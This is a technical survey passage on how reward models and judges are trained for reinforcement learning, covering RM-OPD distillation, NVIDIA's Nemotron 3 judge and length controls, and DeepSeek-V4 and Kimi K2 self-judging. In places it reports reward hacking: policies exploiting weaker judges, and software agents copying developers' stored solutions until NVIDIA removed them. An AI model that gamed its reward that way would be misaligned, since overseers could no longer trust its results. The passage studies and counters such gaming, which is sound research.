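Developers usually train a judge for several domains by running GRPO on the pooled preference pairs. Su and colleagues did this with a growing set of domains. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the judges' accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Training pairs | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
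|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.58 | 86.79 | 71.89 |
| Mathematics | 96.42 | 91.57 | 68.92 |
| Mathematics and code | 93.96 | 93.39 | 67.97 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 92.62 | 93.80 | 82.16 |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics judging score from 86.58 to 96.42 but lowered the safety judging score from 71.89 to 68.92. It also raised the code judging score by almost five points, although the training data contained no code pairs.

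The later rows, labelled "+Math", "+Code" and "+Safety", appear to be separate runs on growing mixtures rather than three stages of training one judge, because the last row is identical to the scores of the judge trained on all three domains together. On this reading, adding code pairs lowered the mathematics score by 2.46 points and the safety score by 0.95. Adding safety pairs then raised the safety score to 82.16 and lowered the mathematics score by another 1.34 points.

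Some of these changes are very small. RewardBench has 447 mathematics pairs, so 1.34 points is six pairs. Over four benchmarks, adding code raised the mathematics average from 83.87 to 84.71, while adding safety lowered it to 81.76. This three-point drop may not be entirely due to interference. The team also trained a judge on mathematics alone to serve as a teacher, and it averaged 86.91, three points more than the mathematics-only judge in the series, so two runs with similar descriptions differed by as much as the drop.

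### How one domain's update affects another

A short derivation shows when domains interfere. Let $L_d$ be the loss on domain $d$, which training tries to lower, and let $g_d$ be its gradient with respect to the judge's weights $\theta$. Mixed training lowers the weighted sum $\sum_d \lambda_d L_d$, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_d \lambda_d\, g_d.$$

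For a small step, the loss on domain $e$ changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with $\Delta\theta$. Separating domain $e$ from the others gives

$$\Delta L_e \approx g_e \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \|g_e\|^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} \lambda_d\, g_e \cdot g_d\Big].$$

The term with $\|g_e\|^2$ always lowers the loss on $e$. The gradient from another domain $d$ lowers it further if the inner product $g_e \cdot g_d$ is positive, and pushes it up if the inner product is negative, in which case the two gradients conflict.

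Suppose a judge had only two weights, with the gradients $g_m = (3, 0)$ for mathematics and $g_s = (-1, 1)$ for safety. Their inner product is −3. With equal weights of ½ and a step size of 0.1, the losses change by

$$\Delta L_m \approx -0.1\left[\tfrac{9}{2} - \tfrac{3}{2}\right] = -0.3, \qquad \Delta L_s \approx -0.1\left[\tfrac{2}{2} - \tfrac{3}{2}\right] = +0.05.$$

The combined loss falls by 0.125, so training seems to be going well, but the judge gets worse at safety because safety has the shorter gradient. When two equally weighted domains conflict, only the loss of the domain with the shorter gradient can rise. The other domain's loss still falls, but more slowly.

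Removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them can reduce the damage. In the example, this turns $(3, 0)$ into $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. The same step then lowers the mathematics loss by 0.225 and the safety loss by 0.05. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply this correction separately to each module of a policy. They found that gradients often conflicted during mixed training on mathematics and chat, with the main Skywork model scoring the chat responses. Compared with ordinary mixed training, their method raised the average score over mathematics, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points on a Llama model and 4.5 on a Qwen model.

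Su and colleagues infer conflicts in their judges from benchmark scores, which are weaker evidence than gradient measurements. The formula also describes only a single small step. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports an experiment on mixed policy training in which the gradients agreed in nine of 16 repetitions, but an update could substantially worsen performance on a task even when they agreed.

### A reward that depends only on the verdict

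Su and colleagues also blame the reward. As in RM-R1, a judge in mixed training is rewarded for naming the right response, and GRPO gives every token of a judgment the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces false claims when the verdict is right and penalizes sound reasoning when the verdict is wrong.

A policy that solves mathematics problems has the same difficulty, but it will rarely guess a correct answer, whereas a judge that chooses between two responses can guess right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones. When a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model chose the right response, its critique was flawed in 44% of cases, compared with 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true rates may be lower, because a critique could also count as flawed if it gave a valid reason that the human annotators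 did not mention.

Wang's team, *Judging the Justification* (2026) and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* all add a training signal for the quality of the critique. RM-OPD instead has a teacher grade each token.

### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a text and a teacher model grades every token of it. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the method with learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, which is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your moves.

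The teacher doesn't need to write anything. It reads the student's text and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. If the student gave a token the probability $p_t$ and the teacher gives it $q_t$, the token's advantage is

$$a_t = \log q_t - \log p_t.$$

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.05, the token's advantage is −2.3, so training makes it less likely. A token with 0.2 from the student and 0.8 from the teacher gets +1.4. The average of $-a_t$ over the student's text is the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. It is called "reverse" because the average is over the student's text instead of the teacher's.

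Suppose a student judge accepts a false step in a proof and then picks the wrong response. A good teacher gives low probability to the words that accept the step, so those words get a large penalty. The verdict may get almost no penalty, because it follows from what the student has already written. Thinking Machines saw this pattern with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalized the tokens that led the student to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong answer at the end.

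Grading every token also speeds up learning. Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in seven to ten times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken. This doesn't reduce the compute for the whole procedure, however, because the teacher still has to be trained by reinforcement learning.

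### Three teachers for one student

Su and colleagues collected 74,086 preference pairs, about a third from each domain. The safety pairs include both harmful requests and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse. For each domain, the team trained a teacher with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing bad formatting. The student started from the same untrained model as the teachers. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this approach to combine policies and found that starting the student and teachers from the same model was critical for stable training.

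At each step, the student writes eight judgments for each of 128 pairs, drawn equally from the three domains. The teacher for the pair's domain grades every token. The student learns only from these grades and gets no reward for a correct verdict. The student's prompt doesn't name the domain, so the trained judge can work without a domain label.

Equal numbers of pairs do not give the domains equal influence, because judgments of mathematics are much longer. Mathematics accounted for 63.3% of the student's tokens, code for 22.0% and safety for 14.8%. If every token counted equally, mathematics would have more than four times the weight of safety. The team therefore multiplies each token's advantage by

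$$\kappa_d = \frac{\text{target share of domain } d}{\text{actual token share of domain } d}.$$

With a target of one third for each domain, the factors are about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. In practice, the team computes them separately for each small batch. This reweighting changes the weights $\lambda_d$ in the derivation above but not the angle between two gradients.

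The teachers can also read criteria that the student doesn't see. For mathematics, the teacher is instructed to solve the problem before comparing the responses and to prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one. For code, it is instructed to trace both programs on edge cases, such as empty or very large inputs. Under the safety criteria, refusing a harmless request is a failure, and so is a "refusal" that still provides harmful instructions. The student has to match the probabilities of a teacher that has read these criteria, so it learns to apply them without having them in its prompt.

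### Results on eight benchmarks

The team repeated the whole procedure with a second starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows average accuracy over 16 parts of eight benchmarks, all on mathematics, code or safety. In the last row, each teacher judged only its own domain.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 66.31 | 63.08 |
| Mixed training | 71.45 | 72.72 |
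| RM-OPD | 75.41 | 76.06 |
| Three separate teachers | 77.41 | 75.11 |

RM-OPD beat mixed training by 3.96 points on the Qwen model and 3.34 on the DeepSeek model, reported relative gains of 5.55% and 4.60%. It was ahead in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Both methods used the same starting models and preference pairs, but RM-OPD also needed three trained teachers before distillation, so the two methods may not have used equal computation.

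RM-OPD's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning grew with the number of domains. When the DeepSeek model trained only on mathematics, RM-OPD reached a mathematics average of 84.10, compared with 83.87 for ordinary reinforcement learning. With all three domains, the averages were 86.02 and 81.76. This suggests that the method helps mainly with combining domains.

On the Qwen model, RM-OPD closed about two thirds of the gap between mixed training and the separate teachers. On RMB's safety questions, however, it scored 73.85, below both the untrained model (78.38) and the safety teacher (78.95), so combining the judges made the student worse at these questions.

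Such losses can occur because distillation does not remove gradient conflicts. The three teachers still change the same weights, and the derivation also applies to their loss functions. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem when combining policies. Distillation from a medical teacher alone raised a 4-billion-parameter student's medical accuracy from 41.01 to 47.90. Adding a mathematics teacher left it at 39.45, and adding a code teacher instead left it at 40.75, both below where it started. The mathematics and code teachers worked well together.

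The reweighting experiment suggests that unequal token shares also hurt the student's performance. Without reweighting, the DeepSeek student's average fell by 3.43 points in code and 2.48 in safety, while its mathematics average hardly changed. Most of the loss in code came from JudgeBench, where the student answered seven fewer of the 73 questions correctly.

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for balancing domains. The team combined 3-billion-parameter policies for mathematics, code and instruction following. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total but contributed only 0.99% of the tokens used for the updates, because the responses were short. Plain distillation scored 28.05, slightly below mixed training at 28.96. The score rose to 31.24 after the team balanced the token shares, gave more weight to domains that lagged behind their teachers,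 and recalculated outdated rewards. The team concluded that the unequal shares did more harm than disagreement among the teachers did.

### Why the student sometimes beat its teachers

On the DeepSeek model, the student scored 0.95 points higher than its teachers on average, and this lead came from its safety scores. On the 12 benchmark parts that the team used for its detailed experiments, the student averaged 78.60 in safety, compared with 76.38 for the safety teacher. The student scored slightly lower than the other two teachers, with 73.85 against 74.05 in code and 86.02 against 86.91 in mathematics.

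Su and colleagues call this an emergent "teacher-surpassing" effect and attribute it to synergy between domains. The written criteria could be a simpler explanation. The teachers had the criteria in their prompts when they graded the student, but the benchmark tests used a neutral prompt without them. The criteria raised the student's average over the 12 parts from 77.79 to 79.49, with the largest gain in safety. The teachers averaged 79.11, so the student would have scored below them without the criteria. Testing the teachers with the criteria in their prompts would show whether the student had really surpassed them.

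The criteria also made the student's judgments about a quarter longer, from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens on average, so part of the gain may come simply from more reasoning.

The team's examples show how the judgments changed. One user asks how to "destroy" an opponent in chess. The judge from mixed training took the word literally and preferred a refusal, while the RM-OPD judge preferred ordinary chess advice. Another user wants a program that multiplies the odd digits of a number and returns 0 if there are none. The judge from mixed training preferred the shorter of two programs because of its length, although that program returns 0 whenever the product is 1 and so gives the wrong result for the number 1.

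The RM-OPD judge traced the faulty program on the number 1, found the bug and chose the correct program. But its reasoning also claimed that the faulty program handles 11 correctly, which is false because the product is again 1. Grading every token had not eliminated false claims from reasoning that led to correct verdicts.

### Beyond the three domains

None of the teachers specialized in conversation or writing. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the DeepSeek student scored 60.98%, compared with 59.43% for the untrained model and 58.14% for mixed training. Guessing would give about 50%. On RMB's writing tests in which a judge must prefer the best response to every alternative, the student scored 52.32% for creative writing and 52.70% for professional content, 5.30 and 6.75 points more than mixed training. Mixed training was better at comparing just two pieces of creative writing, scoring 67.72%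 against the student's 64.96%. These results suggest that a developer who wants a good judge of conversation would still have to train a teacher for it.

Each new teacher needs preference data and its own reinforcement-learning run. The teacher must use the same tokens as the student and provide their probabilities, which rules out closed models that return only text. Each pair goes to only one teacher. If a user asks for a program that could break into other people's computers, the code teacher would check whether the program works and the safety teacher would check whether anyone should provide it, but the student would learn from only one of them, including that teacher's confident mistakes.

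Su and colleagues did not test judges larger than 7 billion parameters, and they do not report training a policy with RM-OPD. Such training would take a lot of compute, because judging all 120 pairs among 16 responses to one prompt would use about 527,000 tokens, at an average of 4,395 per pair.

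## Nemotron 3: a reward model beside verifiers in one training run

NVIDIA trains its open Nemotron 3 language models partly against a pairwise judge more than 30 times the size of RM-OPD's. To save computation, it skips most of the comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the first and smallest model of the series, which has 31.6 billion parameters but uses 3.2 billion of them for each token. Verifiers score most of Nano's training tasks, and the judge scores conversations because they have no answer key.

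### Training the judge

NVIDIA built the judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an Alibaba reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active for each token. The company chose a generative judge because earlier work suggested that such judges generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. Two of the three works it cites, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, included no policy training, so they are weak evidence about reward hacking.

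The training data combined HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences across many tasks and languages, with part of a collection of 140,000 human choices from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. NVIDIA made a third set from safety prompts. It paired a safe response with an unsafe one for each harmful prompt. For harmless prompts, it paired an ordinary answer with a needless refusal so that the judge would also learn to penalize excessive caution. Five open models wrote the candidate responses.

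The judge reads the conversation so far, a new request and two responses. It discusses their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1, if the first response is far better, to 6, if the second is far better. NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, sampling eight judgments for each of 128 pairs per step. Each judgment earns

$$R = -10F - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |q - q^*|,$$

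where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the judge's helpfulness scores, $q$ is its ranking score, and the stars mark the correct values from the training data. $F$ is 1 if the judgment breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect judgment earns 0.

This reward differs from the ±1 reward of DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, which depends only on which response wins. Suppose the correct helpfulness scores are 4 and 3 and the correct ranking is 3, meaning the first response is slightly better. A judgment of 3, 4 and 4 ranks the wrong response higher and gets −3. A judgment of 5, 1 and 1 ranks the right response higher but exaggerates its lead, and gets −5. The formula therefore trains the judge to estimate how large a preference is, but it sometimes rewards a narrow mistake more than an exaggerated correct verdict. It also ties the scores to the scale in the training data, so if the labels are consistent,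 a 4 for a poem should mean about the same as a 4 for advice.

NVIDIA also showed the judge every pair in both orders to discourage a preference for one position. During training, the judge's accuracy rose steadily on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal validation set.

### Sixteen comparisons instead of 120

NVIDIA trained the policy on the same prompts it had used to train the judge, so the judge had already seen the prompts but not the policy's responses to them. Each step covered 128 prompts with 16 responses each. NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a ring and compared each one with the next, which took 16 judgments per prompt, or 2,048 per step. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments per prompt, or 15,360 per step.

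Each response takes part in two comparisons, once in the first position and once in the second. Its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. The ranking score matters only if both responses in a comparison get the same helpfulness score. In that case the scores change to

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - q), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (q - 3.5).$$

If both responses get a 4 and the ranking is 2, the tiebreaker changes the scores to 5.5 and 2.5, which are three points apart. But scores of 4 and 3 with the same ranking stay only one point apart.

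The ring also makes rewards depend partly on chance. The judge never compares most pairs of the 16 responses, and it may score a mediocre response more generously beside a bad one than beside an excellent one. Comparing all 120 pairs would largely average out such effects.

Even with the shortcut, judging takes a lot of compute. The judge uses about seven times as many parameters per token as Nano and writes out its reasoning for each of the 2,048 comparisons.

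### Keeping responses short

When the judge's scores were the only reward, responses quickly became longer, mostly because the policy wrote more reasoning before its answer. The judge reads only the answer, so NVIDIA does not regard this as reward hacking. NVIDIA compares it to DeepSeek-R1, which earned higher rewards by reasoning for longer. But most prompts in the RLHF data do not need extensive reasoning.

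NVIDIA therefore rewards responses for being shorter than others in the same group. If $\ell_i$ is the length of the reasoning in response $i$, its weight is

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}.$$

The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average from each weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. If four responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, their rewards change by +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. NVIDIA makes a second adjustment of the same form for the length of the answer.

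The response with the shortest reasoning also gets a bonus of 0.5, and so does the one with the shortest answer. A response gets these bonuses only if its judge score is at or above the group's 80th percentile. NVIDIA added this condition so that the policy would not learn to write short, poor answers.

But the condition does not apply to the first two adjustments. A response with the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer gains one point relative to a response with the longest of both, which is a lot on a scale from 1 to 5. The size of the gain does not depend on how much the lengths differ. If the reasoning in a group ranges only from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the response with the shortest reasoning still gains half a point relative to the one with the longest, just as it would if the range were 1,000 to 10,000.

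Verbosity fell by 30% during training, without a loss of accuracy. In the final evaluation, Nano scored 67.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 57.8 for an Alibaba model of similar size. On the creative-writing part of the test, Nano scored slightly lower than the Alibaba model, 63.2 against 66.0. These scores reflect the whole pipeline, so they do not isolate the effect of the judge or the length control.

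Length control is simpler with a verifier, because developers can limit it to correct answers so that wrong answers gain nothing by being short. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a rule for training on questions about videos. A correct response keeps its full reward if its reasoning has up to 1,024 tokens. The reward then falls gradually to 95% of the full amount at 4,096 tokens and stays there for longer reasoning.

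NVIDIA describes this as a preference of at most 5%, which is true of the reward. But if all 16 responses are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and standard GRPO would turn even slight differences into full-sized advantages.

Length rewards can also teach a separate mode that users can switch on. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training a low-effort mode with a reward that depended on both correctness and the number of tokens. Only 2% of the prompts, and later 1%, used this mode. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that a similar medium-effort mode used about 2.5 times fewer tokens than the regular mode, but accuracy fell by about 7%.

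### Which scorer each domain gets

The next table lists the scorers for Nano, with approximate numbers of training tasks.

| Domain | Scorer | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Check of the answer | 121,000 |
| Science questions | Check of the multiple-choice answer | 135,000 |
| Competition programming | Up to 50 unit tests per problem | 22,000 |
| Output in a prescribed data format | Check of the format | 9,000 |
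| Instructions with checkable constraints | Rule | 46,000 |
| Subtle instructions over several turns | General language model as judge | 3,000 |
| Questions about several long documents | General language model as judge | 12,000 |
| Office and banking tasks with software tools | Check of the final state of a database | 1,700 |
| Conversation and safety | Trained reward model | Separate preference data |

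Only about 15,000 of the roughly 350,000 tasks outside the preference data need a language model as judge. NVIDIA keeps the proportions of the domains fixed in every batch, so a domain's share of the training does not depend on how many tasks it has.

Before reinforcement learning, NVIDIA removed tasks that the policy always solved. It then trained on tasks with a high success rate first and gradually moved to tasks with a lower one. When it sampled tasks randomly instead, training favored the easier tasks and the policy did not learn the harder ones effectively.

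Each domain has an environment with its own server. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym software sends each response to the server for its domain, and that server returns a reward. The training program can treat all rewards alike, whether they come from a unit test or a judge, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt.

Routing also means that each response is rewarded only for what its environment measures. In the data-format tasks, the policy has to summarize a document as JSON, a structured text format for software, and it gets the reward if the output has the right structure. NVIDIA left out any reward for the content "for simplicity", so a false summary in valid JSON gets the same reward as an accurate one. The general reward model could assess the content, but it isn't used for these tasks.

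Later models use more environments. Super trained on 21, including ones for formal proofs, avoiding needless refusals, resisting attempts to bypass safety training, and instructions with a fixed grading rubric. Nemotron 3.5 added 2,847 programming problems from past olympiads and a set of tasks that require searching company filings. Verifiers and judges have also become less distinct. In later reasoning-focused training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general language model, checked the answers in mathematics and science.

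### From separate stages to a joint one

Earlier Nemotron models trained on different tasks in separate stages. NVIDIA (2025), in a white paper on the Nemotron 3 series, reports that this often weakened some of the model's abilities, and that training on all tasks together was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall. The white paper includes chat among these tasks, but Nano still had a separate RLHF stage. Later models brought RLHF and multi-task training closer together.

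| Model | Total and active parameters | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 31.6 and 3.2 billion | RLVR, then RLHF, then RLVR again |
| Super | 120 and 12 billion | RLVR together with the judge, then software engineering, then RLHF |
| Ultra | 550 and 55 billion | One stage for all environments, including chat, followed by specialists |
| 3.5 Super | 120 and 12 billion | RLVR and RLHF in one stage, followed by specialists |
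| 3.5 Lightning | 30 and 3 billion | RLVR only |

Super's first stage combined all 21 environments, so that every update would reflect the full range of tasks and no ability would decline unnoticed. NVIDIA used the judge throughout this stage. Software engineering was trained separately because an agent that repairs a program takes much longer to finish than a model that answers a question, and would hold up the rest of the batch. A final stage used only RLHF, to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

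Ultra returned to a single training stage covering everything from mathematics to chat and software engineering. Each step used 8,192 responses, four times as many as for Nano. Scores rose from 55.7 to 82.7 on customer-service tasks for a telephone company, from 14.3 to 31.0 on difficult web searches, and from 62.3 to 78.4 on instruction following, but fell from 85.1 to 84.5 on olympiad mathematics. NVIDIA found that with so many environments, each batch had few samples from any one domain, which made the training signal for each domain weak. It therefore added specialist models and distilled them into one model.

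Nemotron 3.5 Super, from October 2026, explicitly combines RLVR and RLHF. Each sample goes to the verifier or reward model for its environment, and the updates from both change the same policy. NVIDIA says this stage is meant to improve general abilities and prepare the model for specialization. It gives no separate reason for the merger, but its earlier argument for training on all tasks together would apply. The change is smaller than the new name suggests, because Super's first stage had already combined verifiers with the judge.

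### A larger judge with changing criteria

Along with changing the pipeline, NVIDIA trained a new judge for Super that can follow principles in its prompt, mainly to control how the model describes its identity and handles safety. For example, a principle might require an answer about the model's origin to name its developer. A general preference for helpful answers would not be enough to enforce this.

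This flexibility became more useful for Ultra, whose chat training ran over several rounds. After each round, NVIDIA tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses, then collected prompts that targeted them. NVIDIA could then give the judge new principles without retraining it.

NVIDIA also observed that larger, more capable policies were more likely to exploit the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one. Judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases" remained. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge from Ultra, with more training data. This judge activates 55 billion parameters per token, compared with 22 billion for the old one. If stronger policies always need stronger judges, the compute needed for judging will grow along with the compute needed for the policy. NVIDIA bases its observation on its own training and does not report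 a controlled comparison of judges of different sizes.

NVIDIA trained a variant of this judge for the chat specialist of Nemotron 3.5, with a penalty on the length of the judge's reasoning. The penalty, together with faster text generation, made training substantially faster. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), on a compressed model for personal computers, also reports using an Ultra judge with such a penalty.

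NVIDIA stopped using the ring of comparisons for the 3.5 specialist as well. The judge now compares all 16 responses with the same fixed response, written by Google's Gemma 4 31B, so a response's score no longer depends on whether its neighbor is weak or strong. Unlike the win-or-loss rewards in the Skill-RM experiment, graded scores can still distinguish between two responses that both beat the fixed one.

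The reward also changed. Ultra's judge scored the responses on each principle and then gave an overall score, and only the overall score counted. The new reward is the average of the scores on the individual criteria. If a response gets 5 for clarity, 5 for detail and 1 for accuracy, the average is 3.7, while an overall score could be 2 because the error makes the rest worthless. Averaging prevents the judge from ignoring a criterion, but it also lets a high score on one criterion make up for failure on another.

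On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 52.7 and the much larger Ultra scored 34.3. Ultra did better on IFBench, which tests instruction following with automatic checks, scoring 82.9 to Nemotron 3.5 Super's 70.9. The two models differ in many other ways, so the changes to the judge may explain little of either gap. NVIDIA also used the internal benchmark to assess the chat specialist during development, which makes it a less independent test than IFBench.

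### Rewards for tasks with hundreds of steps

In a long task, a single score at the end gives little information about each step. When NVIDIA trained a software-engineering specialist for Ultra, the agent could take up to 200 turns to read a program's code, edit it and run commands. Hidden tests then gave the result a reward of 1 or 0. If the agent finds and fixes the fault but breaks something else on the last turn, GRPO discourages the good steps along with the bad one.

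NVIDIA acknowledges that this reward can wrongly encourage or discourage parts of an attempt, and it made several corrections. It excluded attempts that ran out of time or turns, since their failure does not mean the steps were wrong. It also gave negative advantages directly to the tokens of malformed commands, regardless of the final result.

Another correction addressed reward hacking. The tasks come from real software projects, and a project's stored history can include the developers' own solution. An agent that copies it would pass even a perfectly accurate test suite without solving the problem. NVIDIA deleted all later changes from the history and blocked commands that could download them again.

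For most agent tasks, NVIDIA used PivotRL, a method that rewards single steps. Super was the first model in the series to use it. PivotRL starts with recordings of a stronger model completing a task and selects the turns where the policy is unsure what to do next. The policy proposes an action for each of these turns, and the reward depends on how well that action matches the stronger model's. The match doesn't have to be exact, so if the stronger model searched a folder for a function's name, a slightly different search command could also earn credit.

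PivotRL takes much less compute than running whole tasks, because the policy writes only one step at a time. NVIDIA also found that imitating the same recordings often damaged the model's other abilities, while PivotRL avoided this. Its main limitation is that it relies on an expert. A good action that the expert did not take may receive no reward, and the method needs recordings of successful attempts, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

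Partial credit for the final result is another way to get more information from a long task, but the score can rise even if the model completes no more tasks. To train Bolt, NVIDIA used simulated tasks that require many software tools. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of such tasks, a grader scores several claims in each answer, and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. Training raised the share of passed tasks from about 48% to 56%. Further training continued to raise the average claim scores but not the share of passed tasks.

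Scoring agents also places heavy demands on the training system. Each attempt needs an isolated copy of a computer environment, and an attempt could last up to two hours in the specialized agent training for Nemotron 3.5. During reinforcement learning for Ultra, these environments and the agents' use of tools caused 36% of the software failures.

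## DeepSeek-V4: the model as its own judge, with specialists trained separately

NVIDIA built a larger judge because its more capable policies exploited the smaller one. DeepSeek doesn't need a separate judge that keeps up with the policy, because the model in training grades its own responses on tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two language models, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active per token) and Flash with 284 billion (13 billion active). DeepSeek also dropped mixed training, in which one policy learns from several domains in the same run. It now trains a specialist for each domain and distills the specialists into one model.

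### The policy grades its own responses

DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases wherever they work. For other tasks, it trained two separate reward models for DeepSeek-R1, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For DeepSeek-V4, it instead collected prompts with rubrics, and a generative reward model grades each response by its rubric. The policy itself is this reward model, so the same network writes and grades the responses.

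Suppose a user asks for an email declining a wedding invitation, and the rubric requires a clear refusal, warm congratulations and no invented excuse. The policy generates several emails. The same network then assesses each email in writing against the rubric and gives the email a score, which GRPO uses as the reward. The assessments are also text generated by the network, so training can improve them too. DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to both answering and judging, updating the same weights.

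DeepSeek does not specify which judgments earn a reward. Its earlier judge, DeepSeek-GRM, received +1 when it gave the highest score to the response labeled best, and DeepSeek could reward V4's judgments the same way with a modest set of human labels. DeepSeek-GRM also had to generate its own criteria, while V4 starts from a rubric.

### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Moonshot AI used a similar method a year earlier. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for creative writing, open-ended questions and other tasks without a checkable answer. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on public and in-house preference data so that it could judge responses. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt, and a K2 critic ranks them by comparing them in pairs.

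The critic uses three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Unless Moonshot makes a rubric mandatory, the critic may weigh it against its own "internal priors". This helps when a rubric fits a prompt badly, but it also lets the critic favor whatever the policy already tends to write.

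Moonshot keeps updating the critic with responses to prompts that have verifiable rewards. If K2 writes a correct and an incorrect solution to an equation, a verifier can identify the correct one, and the critic can learn from that result. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgment of essays and advice too. The RM-OPD experiments give some reason to doubt this, because training a judge on mathematics made it better at judging code but worse at judging safety.

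Moonshot supplemented K2's self-judging with other checks. A separately trained judge checked responses sentence by sentence for factual claims that the context did not support. For complex instructions, Moonshot used code, a language-model judge, and an extra check for responses that falsely claimed to have followed the instruction.

### Shared ability and shared mistakes

The main argument for self-judging is that the judge improves along with the policy, while a fixed judge falls behind. For example, the specially trained RM-R1 did much worse on JudgeBench than a newer general model. A policy that has learned to find errors in its own proofs can use the same skill to grade proofs. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores highly robust and that the method performs better with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Self-judging also avoids keeping a second large model in memory.

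The same arrangement can reinforce a mistake. Grapefruit juice can raise the cholesterol drug simvastatin to dangerous levels in the blood. Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a question about this combination, of which six wrongly call it safe and two warn against it. A judge that makes the same mistake gives the six a reward of 1 and the two a reward of 0. GRPO then assigns advantages of +0.54 to the wrong answers and −1.62 to the correct ones, so the policy becomes less likely to give the warning. A judge from another developer could also be wrong about simvastatin, but it would share the policy's mistakes less often.

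A rubric would prevent this if its author knew about the interaction and mentioned it, but checking mathematics answers, as Moonshot does, would not. Human labels help only where they cover the mistaken belief, so the small number of annotations that DeepSeek presents as an advantage also limits how many shared mistakes the labels can correct.

Rewards also become harder to interpret when the judge changes during training. If the average score rises from 6 to 8, the responses may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Moonshot says the critic's standards recalibrate "in lockstep" with the policy, and counts this as a benefit. A developer would still need a fixed outside judge or human evaluators to tell whether the policy is getting better.

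Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, in describing its method, reports training the same policy once with itself as the judge and once with a separate judge. That comparison would show which judge works better. DeepSeek gives no figures for the judge's accuracy or the number of annotations. Moonshot says its method improved creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding of what users want, but it gives no figures either.

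### How well models judge their own answers

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) provides some evidence from smaller models. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14 million examples, then trained six versions of it by reinforcement learning. Five were specialists, one each in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and the use of software tools. The sixth learned from all five domains together. The team also combined the specialists, once by distillation and once by merging their weights.

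Each model then judged its own responses on four benchmarks, in two tests. In one, it saw only the final answer and judged whether that answer was correct. In the other, it saw only the reasoning and judged whether that reasoning would support a correct answer. The table gives average judging scores.

| Model | Judging the answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 83.3 |
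| Mathematics specialist | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Tool-use specialist | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Mixed training | 73.9 | 58.1 |
| Specialists combined by distillation | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Specialists combined by merging weights | 80.6 | 82.3 |

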